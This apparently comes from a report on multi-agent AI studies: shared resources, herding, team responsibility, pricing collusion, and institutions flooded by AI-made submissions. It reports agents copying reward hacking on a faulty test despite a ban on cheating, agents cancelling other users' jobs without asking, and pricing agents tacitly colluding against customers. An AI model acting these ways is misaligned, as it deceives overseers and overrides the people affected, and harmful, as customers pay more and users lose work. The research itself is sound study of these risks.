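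The other participants are also not all copies of the agent. A test with 20 agents would have predicted an average of 96 minutes, but when five of the 20 drivers were people the average was 71, and the agents' users bore most of the delay. Testing the agent at several levels of adoption, say with 5, 10 and 15 agents among 20 drivers, would have shown this, but the other drivers would have had to be people, because the people adapted. When agents talk to one another, the reviewer also has to get their arrangement right. In *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (Bajaj, Singh and colleagues, 2026), four agents assessed loan applications in turn, and changing only the order in which they spoke moved the approval rate by 14 percentage points or more, even with large models.

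Knowing the worst case is also not enough to estimate its probability. A bank that learns all its chatbots could fail together still has to decide how many spare employees to pay, and that depends on whether such a failure might happen once a year or once a century. Estimating the frequency requires failure records from many companies. It is easier to start with shared errors on test questions. As Kim and colleagues point out, benchmarks often put the same questions to many models, so anyone with the results can also calculate how often the models are wrong together.

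Even a reviewer who finds the harm may be unable to prevent it alone. Developers have an incentive to fix the traffic problem, because an agent that learned to take the empty route would save each of its early users more than an hour a day. But a company that capped its users' restaurant bookings could lose customers to rivals that didn't.

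## Do assistants that each serve their own user leave the group worse off?

Researchers have begun to run group tests that a clinic or a single company would find hard to arrange. They give several people an assistant each, make them share something scarce, and compare the outcome with what one shared assistant achieves. Separate assistants usually do worse, by anywhere from almost nothing to more than half of what the shared assistant achieves. In several cases, a few lines of instruction closed the gap.

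### One shared assistant or one each

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (*Worse Together*, 2026) built 77 scenarios in which a sensible compromise exists but nobody can have everything, and ran each one in several arrangements. In one, a single agent called the *coordinator* received everybody's requests. In the others, each person had a separate agent, with or without a way to message the others. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol and GPT-5.6-terra, or Alibaba's Qwen3.8-max, though not every model was used in every setting.

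| Setting | Scenarios | What people share | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research computing | 25 | An overnight budget for running jobs on a rented AI model | The value of the finished jobs |
| Software release | 3 | One or two machines that test changes before a deadline | The value of the changes that get in |
| Clinic | 24 | A fully booked calendar | An urgent patient is seen in time, and the patient who made way gets a new appointment |
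| Group orders and trips | 25 | A shared basket or booking | One person's explicit request survives to the end |

In one of the research scenarios, four people wanted 288 million tokens of work from a budget of 100 million, so some jobs could not be done. A token is a short piece of text, the unit in which AI companies measure use. Each separate agent at first knew only how much its own user's jobs mattered. The next table gives the value of the finished work as a percentage of the best possible, averaged over the research scenarios.

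| | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One coordinator | 64% | 32% |
| An agent each, with messages | 30% | 12% |
| An agent each, without messages | 7% | 2% |

Greed explains little of this. As groups grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 82% to 25% for GPT-5.6-sol and from 66% to 10% for Sonnet 5. A group of sixteen therefore had about four active agents with GPT-5.6-sol and fewer than two with Sonnet 5. Paliskara and colleagues also link the low scores to late starts and to money spent on jobs that never finished.

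Agents running on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other people's jobs without asking between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while those running on Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher, so a high total score can hide that one user's agent cancelled another user's overnight work.

Paliskara and colleagues then gave the Claude teams a lead, an extra agent that directed the others and had no jobs of its own. Every version of the lead improved the results at every team size. When the lead was told to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator, though the largest teams did not. In the software setting, teams without a lead reached 81% (Opus 5) and 78% (Sonnet 5) of the achievable value, against 92% and 93% for the coordinator, and they mostly ignored which changes mattered more. Opus 5 agents that knew the release manager's order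 of priority reached about 97%, still without a lead.

The difficulty in these experiments is different from that in the race for check-ups. The clinic's calendar is full, so an urgent patient can get in only if an agent moves a routine appointment and tells the patient who loses it. Between 17 and 52 patients' agents dealt with the clinic in a morning. The facts that made a case urgent arrived in one call in half of the scenarios and over two to five calls in the other half. The table shows the percentage of successful cases.

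| | Facts in one call: coordinator | Facts in one call: an agent each | Facts over several calls: coordinator | Facts over several calls: an agent each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 83 | 71 | 85 | 70 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 89 | 85 | 60 | 45 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 97 | 93 | 93 | 57 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 90 | 90 | 70 | 45 |
| Qwen3.8-max | 92 | 83 | 76 | 68 |

Scattered information explains only part of the gap. For 80% of the patients whom Opus 5 missed when the facts were scattered, some agent had every relevant fact by the end of the run. Agents often had enough information but still chose a gentler option. Opus 5 tended to offer a later day so that nobody had to give up an appointment, and Sonnet 5 offered a place on the waiting list, advice on self-care or the emergency department. Someone reading one of those conversations might find it considerate. Messages between agents didn't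 help much either, since teams without messaging did as well or better with four of the five models.

Three instructions raised the teams' success rate from 70.5% to 95.3% for Opus 5 and from 65.3% to 91.8% for Sonnet 5. Agents had to get an urgent patient a visit the same day and not offer a substitute, act on information about a patient even if it came through someone else's call, and make the booking before ending the call. The coordinators had succeeded 84.3% and 74.2% of the time, respectively. Paliskara and colleagues tested the instructions only on the teams, so a coordinator with the same instructions might have done better still.

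When one person in a group order asked for something specific, such as only a side dish, the coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the separate agents did. The problem was timing. The request was nearly always sent to the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of the runs that agent ordered before the message reached it. Paliskara and colleagues reran the failures with a check that blocked the order until the agent had read all its messages. With the check, 73% of the Opus 5 failures succeeded, compared with 46% when they were rerun without it. Letting only a lead place the order made no real difference.

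A coordinator is a useful benchmark, but one isn't always available. Rita and Robert use products from rival companies, so nobody receives both their requests. The scenarios also contain a conflict by design, so they can't show how often real groups of users face one.

### Nine jobs and two servers

In the road experiment, a shared warning sent most of the agents down the same road. The same team, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, then tested true information in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026). They gave sixteen agents one job each, to finish on either of two servers before a deadline. Server A broke down and came back with room for six jobs a round, while server B could take two. The status report ran two rounds late, so it still listed A as unavailable after A had recovered.

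Hardly any agent checked for itself. In a controlled version of the test, agents chose A in none of 1,152 decisions until the instructions explained that a failed server could recover. Adding this 69-word explanation cut the share of deadlines GPT-6 Luna missed in one version of the full game from 61% to 7%.

Then Ezaki and colleagues looked at what happens once somebody has found out. Nine jobs remain, there is one round left, and every agent reads that a request to A has just succeeded. If *a* agents choose A and *b* choose B, the group finishes

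min(*a*, 6) + min(*b*, 2) jobs

| Agents that choose A (the rest choose B) | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs finished | 6 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 6 |

Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol chose A in all 216 of their decisions, and GPT-6 Luna and Claude Opus 5.5 did so in nearly all of theirs. They finished six jobs and left B idle. When the other eight agents all choose A, an agent has only a six-in-nine chance of a place there but is certain of one at B. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose B, the small server, too often and finished 4.9 jobs on average.

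Agents that read the same text respond with the same probabilities. If they can't talk, the best they can do is to randomise in the same way. When each picks A with probability *p*, the expected number of finished jobs is

Σ C(9, *a*) *p*ᵃ (1 − *p*)⁹⁻ᵃ [min(*a*, 6) + min(9 − *a*, 2)], summed over *a* from 0 to 9

This peaks at 7.4 when *p* is about 0.74. None of the five models reached that level when told only that A had succeeded.

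Ezaki and colleagues then added a number between 0 and 1 to each agent's prompt without explaining what it was for. In some groups all nine agents got the same number, and in others each got a different one.

| Jobs finished, on average | No number | One number for the whole group | A different number for each agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
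| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |

The same 24 numbers appeared in both kinds of group, and Sol chose A almost equally often, 160 times with common numbers and 158 times with different ones. The difference was whether the agents in a group shared a number. Sol seems to apply a threshold to its number. In another test, it never chose B when its number was below 0.7, and it chose B two times in three when the number was higher. Nine agents with nine different numbers therefore split between the servers. If all nine have 0.3, they all go to A, and if all nine have 0.8, most go to B, which has room for two. With a common number, 17 of the 24 Sol groups went entirely to A, and the other seven crowded B and finished between two and four jobs.

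The numbers did not affect Haiku's choices unless it had a rule for using them. Under a rule that sent agents with a number below 0.22 to B and everyone else to A, Haiku and Sol both finished 7.46 jobs. A looser rule, which applied only to agents with low numbers, made Luna's results worse because too many of the other agents also went to B. Telling agents how many competitors they had did not spread out Haiku's choices at all.

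Crowding doesn't always cost anything. With *n* jobs waiting, *h* rounds left and capacities *A* and *B*, the number of jobs lost when everyone picks server A is

min(*n*, *h*(*A* + *B*)) − min(*n*, *hA*)

The formula gives 8 − 6 = 2 for nine jobs and one round, 6 − 6 = 0 for six jobs, and 9 − 9 = 0 for nine jobs and a second round. Haiku's results matched it exactly. So if every patient's assistant asks a clinic for the same Monday slot, the harm depends on how full the week is and whether there is time to ask again.

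### Copying what others have done

The agents at the two servers could not see one another's current choices. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) let agents see what earlier ones had picked. They adapted Music Lab, an experiment published in 2006 in which people chose among 48 unknown songs and some could see how often others had downloaded each one. Each agent read the titles of 48 newly generated songs, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. For each of 13 models, 1,440 agents chose without seeing others' recommendations. Another sixteen groups of 720 saw a running count of recommendations, and half of those groups also saw the songs ranked by popularity.

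To measure herding, Hashemi and colleagues compared each song's share of recommendations in a group that saw the counts (*p*) with its share among the independent agents (*q*):

*D* = Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*), summed over the songs

*D* is zero if the counts change nothing. On average it was about nine times as high for the AI agents as for the people in Music Lab when the songs appeared in random order, and about four times as high when the most popular songs came first. Early leads strongly affected later choices, so identical groups ended up with different hits. In 15 of 16 groups of people, later choices moved back towards the songs that listeners liked when they chose independently. The agents' choices showed no consistent movement of this kind. The comparison is rough, since the people listened to recordings and the agents only read lyrics.

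Stronger models herded less, and GPT-5 came close to the human level with the ordered list. Bajaj and colleagues report the opposite for their loan committees. Agents on large models agreed with one another more than 99.9% of the time and corrected less than 0.1% of errors, while small models agreed about 90% of the time and corrected 20%. The results may differ because the song agents saw only tallies, while the loan agents read one another's arguments. A capable model can probably discount a popularity count more easily than a well-written case for a wrong decision.

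Agents can also copy rule-breaking from other agents. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on six commercial models. Each agent had to write a program that passed a set of tests, but one test was faulty and no correct program could pass it. The instructions forbade cheating. An honest agent could submit a correct program that failed the faulty test, or report the problem. The figures below come from separate experiments.

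| What the agent could see | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Teammates' honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| The same, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A teammate's cheat, which an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |

The reviewer let through only one of 172 cheats, but the rejected work stayed in the shared record, where the other agents could see a method that passed the faulty test. In networks of 256 agents, where each saw the work of six neighbours, Vaid planted a single persistent cheat. The share of cheating agents grew from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds, but warnings from honest agents held it to 12%. In smaller teams with a single cheat to copy, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning cut that number to 12, and a second cut it to 2.

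Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test every time it saw an accepted cheat. Other agents that had seen an accepted cheat often cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, but the effect almost disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first one's notes. These agents were teammates, not rivals, and all the tasks involved programming. An assistant that reads how other people's assistants got past a booking rule is in a similar position, but the experiments didn't test that case.

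### When nobody owns the outcome

A team can do worse than one agent even if all its members want the same thing. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked either one agent or a team of nine to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment costs $4,000 and discharge $500. The program was supposed to catch 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000. It could not do both. Among 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so it had to treat at least 27, and the cheapest way to do that costs

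(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445 per patient

The agents therefore had to choose between money and lives, and the teams chose worse than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases that the program caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and about one point with the less capable Sonnet 4.6. Stronger models did not consistently make worse teams, however. In a second task, where a news recommender had to balance clicks against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models. A good result for one agent, or for a team on another task, is therefore weak evidence of how the next team will do.

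Srinivasan and colleagues trace most of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, the tendency to leave a problem to someone else. A manager agent had split the work among eight programmers. This team was less likely than the single agent to run the whole program on real data, notice that it missed patients, or repair it. The single agent's advantage averaged 24 percentage points across the models. Adjusting statistically for those three behaviours reduced it to about 4 points, so they account for 84% of the advantage. The explanation fits the news recommender less well.

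Peer review and a group chat did not reliably help. Putting one agent in charge of the whole system's safety, and having the manager write a safety specification, brought the sepsis teams back to the single agent's level. Since one company would run all nine agents, a reviewer could find this fault by testing the finished product. In *Worse Together*, no one was responsible for the research computing teams' whole system, because each agent answered to a different person.

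### Fish, contracts and habits

Before these studies, the usual test of cooperation between AI agents was a simulated fishery. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, put five copies of one model around a lake with 100 tonnes of fish. Each month the agents decide how much to catch and then talk. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tonnes. If each agent takes 10 tonnes, the lake refills every month. If each takes 12, 40 tonnes remain and grow to 80. The next catch leaves 20, which grow to 40, and in the third month the agents catch the last of the fish.

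Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models. The best, GPT-4o, kept the lake or one of two similar resources going for a year in 53% of runs, and most of the models never did. Letting the agents talk to each other cut overuse by 21%. Agents also did much better when the prompt made them consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. A reviewer can ask the same question about copies of an assistant.

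Those models are now old, but *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) summarizes later experiments in which stronger reasoning did not reliably lead to cooperation. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six more recent models play four classic games that reward selfishness. One was the prisoner's dilemma, which has the same structure as the race between two companies to skip code review. When the models played once with no further arrangement, all of them defected, meaning they took the selfish option.

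Tewolde and colleagues then changed the rules around the game. Contracts and delegating the decision to a trusted mediator both worked well. Under a contract, both players agree in advance that whoever defects must pay the other enough to make cooperating the better choice even for a selfish agent, much as owing customers compensation made code review worthwhile. Playing many rounds encouraged cooperation with a steady partner, but much less when partners changed, so it may not help two assistants that want the same restaurant table and may never meet again.

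In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), five models played a game in which everyone pays into a pool and, if the pool falls short of a target, all may lose their savings. Most paid roughly a fair share regardless of the risk, even when there was no risk and paying gained them nothing. Models that defect in one game and overpay in another are not consistently cooperative or selfish, so a developer who wants to know how an assistant will behave over a scarce resource has to test it in a similar situation.

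### Agents that cooperate at the customer's expense

Cooperation can also hurt outsiders, as when two shops keep their prices high together. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) gave each of two competing firms an agent and told each agent to maximise long-run profit. The agents could not communicate. In every round, each agent set a price, then saw both prices and its own sales and profit.

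Of every 100 possible sales, firm 1 gets

100 × e^((2 − *p*₁)/0.25) / (e^((2 − *p*₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − *p*₂)/0.25) + 1)

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two prices, and each item costs 1 to make. If the firms compete, neither can gain by changing its price once both charge 1.47. A monopolist who owned both would charge about 1.93. The table shows the profits that follow from the formula.

| | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit | Items sold |
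|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47 | 22.3 | 22.3 | 94 |
| Both charge 1.93 | 33.7 | 33.7 | 73 |
| Firm 1 cuts its price to 1.65, firm 2 stays at 1.93 | 41.2 | 19.5 | 84 |

Undercutting earns firm 1 an extra 7 to 8 points for one round. But if firm 2 responds with a price war and both prices end up at 1.47, firm 1 loses more than 11 points in every later round. An agent that expects retaliation will keep its price unchanged. Customers then pay about 30% more, and about a fifth of those who would have bought go without.

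In 42 runs of 300 rounds, the GPT-4 agents quickly settled on prices above the competitive level. Fish and colleagues tested two versions of the instructions. Neither mentioned cooperation, and a lawyer who read one firm's instructions would find nothing wrong with them. When the prompt repeated that the agent should protect profits, prices were higher, and profits came close to a monopolist's. When it pointed out that a lower price usually sells more, prices were lower but still above the competitive level. To find out why, the researchers rewound finished runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then charged more, so worry about a price war was at least part of the cause. Prices also stayed high in later tests with GPT-5.2.

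*Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) reports that language-model agents also divided markets among themselves in a setting where firms sell several products. But these results are less robust than they appear. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied the sellers, using agents that ran on the open model DeepSeek-R1.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
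|---|---|
| Two that both plan for the long run | 22% |
| One that plans for the long run, one that doesn't | 10% |
| Two, of which one sees less market data | 7% |
| Two long-run planners, one on a larger model | 21% |
| Three long-run planners | 36% |
| Four long-run planners | 11% |
| Five long-run planners | 3% |

Differences between firms usually helped customers, because an impatient or poorly informed seller makes an unspoken agreement on prices hard to maintain. Differences in model size did not help, since the larger model set the price and the smaller one followed. The German petrol stations that adopted pricing programs fit this pattern. Their margins rose only where all the local competitors had also adopted the programs, according to research that Keppo and colleagues cite.

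The agents' technical set-up also affects prices. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) had agents sell identical goods, a market in which most older pricing programs end up charging close to cost. Agents that saw the raw history of both firms' prices and named one price each round kept prices high against each other. Agents that saw a summary of their own profits and chose a spread of prices every 25 rounds gradually lowered them towards the competitive level. Bichler and colleagues conclude that an auditor who examines only the prompt and the model will miss part of the cause of high prices.

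Instructions alone were also a weak remedy. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the experiment by Fish and colleagues with DeepSeek-V3.1 and found milder overcharging, which disappeared on average under the prompt that mentioned lower prices. A warning in the prompt reduced overcharging further but did not eliminate it. Deducting the damages that an overcharging firm could expect to pay brought prices close to the competitive level. Adding a third seller that priced at random lowered prices the most, to below the benchmark for that market. Both of these stronger remedies changed what the agents stood to gain, and neither required proof of the agents' intent.

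### How far the results carry

All these groups are simplified, and most contain copies of one model. Hashemi and colleagues and Srinivasan and colleagues never mixed models within a group, but a town's diners will use several products in several versions. Mixing could weaken an effect, as it did among sellers with different aims, or leave it in place, as it did among sellers using models of different sizes.

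The figures are also less stable than their decimals suggest. Ezaki and colleagues gave GPT-6 Luna the same prompt on several days in October 2026, and the share of agents that chose server A ranged from 27% to 52%. Rankings of models can change too. Opus 5.5 behaved best in Vaid's experiments, but Vaid cites another study in which the earlier Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates far more often than GPT-5.5 did. The mechanisms, however, recurred repeatedly, such as agents crowding together after reading the same message.

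The groups in these experiments are small because larger ones are expensive to run. One run through 74 of the scenarios in *Worse Together*, with Opus 5 and an agent for each user, uses about 3.4 billion tokens. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) reaches larger groups with simpler games, in which an agent only chooses whether to contribute or how much to take. The prompts also stay fixed during these experiments, whereas real users would notice a missed appointment and complain, rewrite their instructions or switch to another assistant. Some problems would then shrink and others would grow, for example if annoyed patients told their assistants to be pushier.

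The remedies often took little effort, such as putting a different number in each prompt, checking for unread messages, or forbidding agents to send urgent patients elsewhere. But nobody could have picked the right one by looking at a single agent, or even by copying what had worked for another group. Having a lead saved the shared research budget but did not help the group orders, and the different numbers spread out Sol's requests but not Haiku's.

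Someone also has to be able to apply the remedy. The owner of an ordering site can refuse an order until the agent has read its messages, and whoever runs a server can assign the jobs. Paliskara and colleagues warn against assuming that a team lead, or even common instructions, will exist when people bring their own agents to a place that nobody manages.

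## Are institutions already overloaded by many people using assistants at once?

Some institutions already receive far more submissions and requests than they used to, and AI probably accounts for much of the increase. Employers, research conferences and restaurants all report increases, with evidence ranging from 2.7 million logged job applications to one restaurant owner's account of a telephone call. Much of the evidence concerns chatbots that write text on request, which are simpler than assistants that book and buy. The effect on recipients is similar, because sending something now takes almost no effort.

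### What the effort was for

When applying takes effort, fewer people apply. The effort can also help identify well-suited applicants, if the work is easier for them than for everyone else. The economist Michael Spence described this kind of *signal* in 1973, and a cover letter is an example. In Knowledge at Wharton's *AI Is Killing the Cover Letter*, a Wharton economist writes that firms sometimes have to sort through 250 or more candidates, and that AI is changing how applicants can show their quality and their interest in a job.

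Suppose 200 people would like a certain job, which is worth $1,000 to whoever gets it. Only 25 of them are suited to it. The employer ignores any letter that doesn't discuss the job in detail. A suited person can write such a letter in an hour, which they value at $20. An unsuited person has to read up on the field first, which takes three hours, or $60. If the 25 suited people apply, each has a one-in-25 chance, worth $40, so writing is worth their while. An unsuited person would be paying $60 for a chance worth less than $40 and stays away. With *G* for the value of the job and *n* for the number of applicants, the letter works as a filter as long as

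(cost to a suited person) < *G*/*n* < (cost to an unsuited person)

Now everyone gets an assistant that writes the letter for 50 cents. All 200 apply, because even a one-in-200 chance is worth $5. The employer receives 200 well-tailored letters, but only one in eight comes from a suited person. If the employer has time to read 25, about three will be from suited people, but the employer can't tell which. A suited applicant who still spends an hour on the letter gives up time worth $20 for a chance worth $5, so nobody has a reason to go back to writing their own.

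The applicants as a group now spend $100 on letters instead of $500. But suited applicants now gain an average of $4.50, down from $20, and the employer usually hires the wrong person.

A fee would not fix this. If the employer charged $40 per application, only about 24 people would apply. The employer could read all of their applications, but on average only three of the applicants would be suited, because the fee is the same for everyone. The employer needs a hurdle that is easier for suited people, such as a conversation about the work.

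### 2.7 million applications

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) provides the most thorough measurement of this mechanism. It uses internal records from Freelancer.com, where employers post one-off tasks and freelancers apply with a short letter and a price. The sample contains about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, posted between January 2021 and July 2024, and the paper splits them into those posted before and after the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022.

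A language model scored how well each letter fitted its job using nine questions, such as whether the writer had read the details of the job post and understood the goal. Questions about the particular job counted double, and a letter that nearly copied another by the same worker scored zero on them. In a small sample, the model's scores were at least as close to a human reader's as two human readers' scores were to each other.

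| | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Applications per job | 29 | 63 |
| Applications the employer probably considered, per job | 12 | 17 |
| Average time spent on an application | 1.5 minutes | 1.1 minutes |
| Average tailoring score, out of 18 | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Value to employers of a clearly better-tailored letter | $26 | $15 |

The later figures in the last three rows cover jobs posted from late March 2024 onwards. "Clearly better" means one standard deviation above average. The dollar value is the price cut that would have raised a worker's chances by the same amount, and the average bid was just under $150. Employers read more applications, but the number they never considered rose from about 17 to 45 per job.

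Before ChatGPT, the letters were informative even though they took a minute and a half to write. A worker's letters were usually better tailored when they took longer to write, and workers who had spent longer were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. After ChatGPT, the tailoring score no longer predicted a good rating. Time spent still did, but employers cannot see it. Among letters written with the site's own AI tool, those that took longer had lower tailoring scores.

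Individual applicants still benefited from using the tool. Galdin and Silbert's estimates imply that an application written with it did about as well as an otherwise similar one written without it and priced $23 lower.

AI fairly clearly caused the change in the letters, since the same workers' average score rose sharply when the site introduced its tool in April 2023. The doubling of applications is harder to attribute to AI. The site's tool wrote 14% of the later applications, and the site cannot tell who used ChatGPT in another window. Other things may also have drawn more people to freelance work in those years.

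Galdin and Silbert used data from before ChatGPT to build a mathematical model of the market, estimating each worker's ability and cost of doing the job from the effort and price the worker chose. They then simulated the same market as if writing took no effort, so that employers learned nothing from a letter. In the simulation, employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. The table shows how this varied with the workers' costs.

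| Change in the chance of being hired | Low-cost workers | High-cost workers |
|---|---|---|
| **Top fifth of ability** | −15% | −24% |
| **Bottom fifth of ability** | +14% | +39% |

Able workers on this site tend to have higher costs, so they lose when employers choose more on price. The average winning bid fell by 5%, and workers as a group lost 4% of their benefit even though they no longer had to spend time writing. Employers broke almost exactly even because lower prices made up for weaker hires, so they may have little financial reason to stop the flood of applications.

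These hiring figures come from a simulation, not observed hiring. The actual shift is probably smaller, because letters lose all their value in the simulation, whereas real letters kept more than half of theirs. The model also leaves out any new ways employers might identify good workers.

The website has mixed incentives. It ranks applicants mainly by their record on the site, which still distinguishes them, but it also sells the writing tool to paying members. In Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin describes employers who receive around 60 applications within a few minutes. An employer who relies on the site's ranking loses little time, but this puts capable newcomers without a record at a disadvantage.

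### Fifty examples of uneven quality

Narayanan, who trusts institutions to adapt, has also collected cases in which they may struggle. *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on* covers 50 kinds of contact that AI has made almost effortless, from scholarship essays and insurance claims to dating messages and fake whistleblower reports, with evidence up to August 2026. He rates the evidence for each kind from one to three stars and marks claims that are unverified, contested or made by an interested party. The stars combine importance, relevance and persuasiveness, so a striking figure can get more stars than a better-supported one.

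The entry on personalised cold emails shows the problem. Four of its seven items carry a warning. The top item reports that AI wrote 51% of spam by April 2025, and two others repeat roughly the same figure. But AI could write half of all spam without anybody receiving more of it, and spam already took so little effort to send that AI could save little more. Another item describes a Californian cybersecurity firm that cut the time to draft a sales email from 15 minutes to 45 seconds, but this doesn't measure any burden on the recipient. Narayanan himself warns that serious writers keep repeating a blogger's prediction that cold email will be practically extinct by 2027.

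The entry on cover letters is much stronger because its main study measures the loss of information directly. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025), which also studied Freelancer.com, compared workers before and after they gained access to the site's AI tool. It found that access made letters fit the job better and brought more replies from employers. According to Narayanan's summary, using AI raised the reply rate by 51%, while the link between a tailored letter and a reply weakened by 51%. Employers paid more attention to previous work instead. The entry also cites an industry report of about 11,000 applications a minute on LinkedIn in July 2025, but that figure doesn't show who got the jobs.

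Using AI may not benefit individuals in every setting. According to *Labor market signals* (2026), AI improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but did not lead to more interviews, because it mostly improved standard passages that recruiters don't weigh heavily. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using AI placed more value on good letters written by people. An applicant could therefore benefit from writing an excellent letter without AI, if recruiters can recognise such a letter.

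Some employers may respond by having a language model read the letters, which saves time but introduces the shared errors that Kim and colleagues measured.

### Twice as many papers for one conference

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions for each of its two previous editions. In November 2026, the public list for STOC 2027 showed 1,665. If each paper needs three reviews, the organisers have to find about 2,600 more reviews than last time.

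The STOC 2027 programme committee changed its rules before the papers arrived. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the committee writes that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. An author may now submit at most five papers. Each submission is public, carries its authors' names, and needs a video in which an author explains the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

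Unlike a fee, most of these hurdles are lower for people who understand their papers. Explaining a proof on video is much easier for someone who has followed it. A public list makes a careless paper embarrassing. The cap makes prolific authors choose their best work, though it does nothing about a thousand people who submit one paper each. The rules also create burdens that have little to do with understanding. The video is harder for researchers who speak poor English or dislike cameras, and reviewers have another thing to look at.

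Many of the extra papers may be good. Feige (2026), in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences*, writes that works done almost entirely by AI tools and comparable in quality to papers at major conferences are becoming more common. Good papers still take time to review, so the conference would be overloaded even if nobody had cheated or cut corners. Feige proposes handling submissions in separate tracks and expects AI to also make reviewing faster and better.

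Conferences have begun using AI to check papers. STOC offered authors an optional automated review before its 2026 deadline, with priority for first-time submissions. AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, gives every 2027 submission an AI-generated review that looks for factual errors. These reviews leave less checking for human reviewers, who must still decide which correct results to accept. Catching mistakes before submission also makes it easier to produce an acceptable paper, so early reviews could increase the number of submissions.

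### A queue at an open-source project

Narayanan's file also lists *pull requests*, which are proposed changes to a program's code, sent to open-source projects. Anyone can send one, and volunteers often do the reviewing. In an invented project, two maintainers can review 20 requests a week between them, at half an hour each. While writing a change takes most of a weekend, 15 arrive each week. Once an assistant can write one in ten minutes, 60 arrive. The queue grows by 40 a week, and after ten weeks it holds 400 requests. At

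waiting time = requests in the queue / requests reviewed per week

a new request waits 20 weeks. It may be the one that repairs a serious security flaw.

Volunteers fall behind once requests pass a threshold. Going from 15 a week to 19 only makes them busier, but at 21 the queue starts to grow and never clears. Testing a contributor's assistant would not show how close the project was to that limit.

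An employer who needs one freelancer can stop reading after 17 applications, but software maintainers lose something whenever they discard a useful change, so more good requests help them if they can review them all. They could limit how many open requests one person may have, accept changes only from people they know, or let an AI do the initial review. Accepting changes only from people they know saves time but shuts out newcomers, from whom the project would recruit its next maintainers. If an AI does the initial review, somebody has to pay for the computing, and the maintainers have to trust its judgement about code they haven't read.

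### Restaurant tables

Restaurants deal with assistants in the full sense, ones that visit booking sites and make telephone calls. The effort of booking mostly served to ration scarce tables, which went to whoever was at the keyboard when bookings opened.

Meta launched Muse in Britain in late November 2026. In *AI Booking Bots Are Flooding UK Restaurants*, Faisal (2026) reports that Dave Strauss, co-owner of the restaurant Bouchon Racine, answered a call from a very realistic voice that seemed slightly off. He asked whether it was a bot, it said yes, and he told it never to call again. Business Quarter's *AI agents complicate restaurant booking operations* (2026) also describes British restaurants struggling with automated requests. Neither article gives a count of the calls.

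In *AI Is Quickly Driving Restaurant Managers Bonkers, On Multiple Fronts*, Barmann (2026) describes trying to book a San Francisco restaurant the moment it released its tables. A month of reservations was gone within about 90 seconds, and he doubts that people booked them by hand. He may be right, but resellers used bots to book popular restaurants long before personal assistants arrived, and a customer can't tell the two apart. Amanda Signorelli, a co-owner of the Golden Steer in New York, said that AI bookings are the most likely to be cancelled and contain the most errors, such as a table for five for a party of two. The cancellations fit a hypothetical assistant that reserves tables at many restaurants and cancels later, but her remark doesn't include a cancellation rate.

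The only figure on scale concerns resellers. In Fox Business' *Restaurateur says 'fighting for our lives' against reservation scalping trend*, an executive of the booking platform Resy said that under 2% of its restaurants were affected, but called the effect on those restaurants profound. Booking platforms could settle the question about assistants by publishing cancellation rates for bookings made by AI agents and by people.

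Restaurants have responded in ways that put the cost on different people:

- *Staff checks.* Before New York changed its law, one restaurateur hired extra people to review bookings every day and cancel suspicious ones, as Fox Business reported. The restaurant pays their wages.
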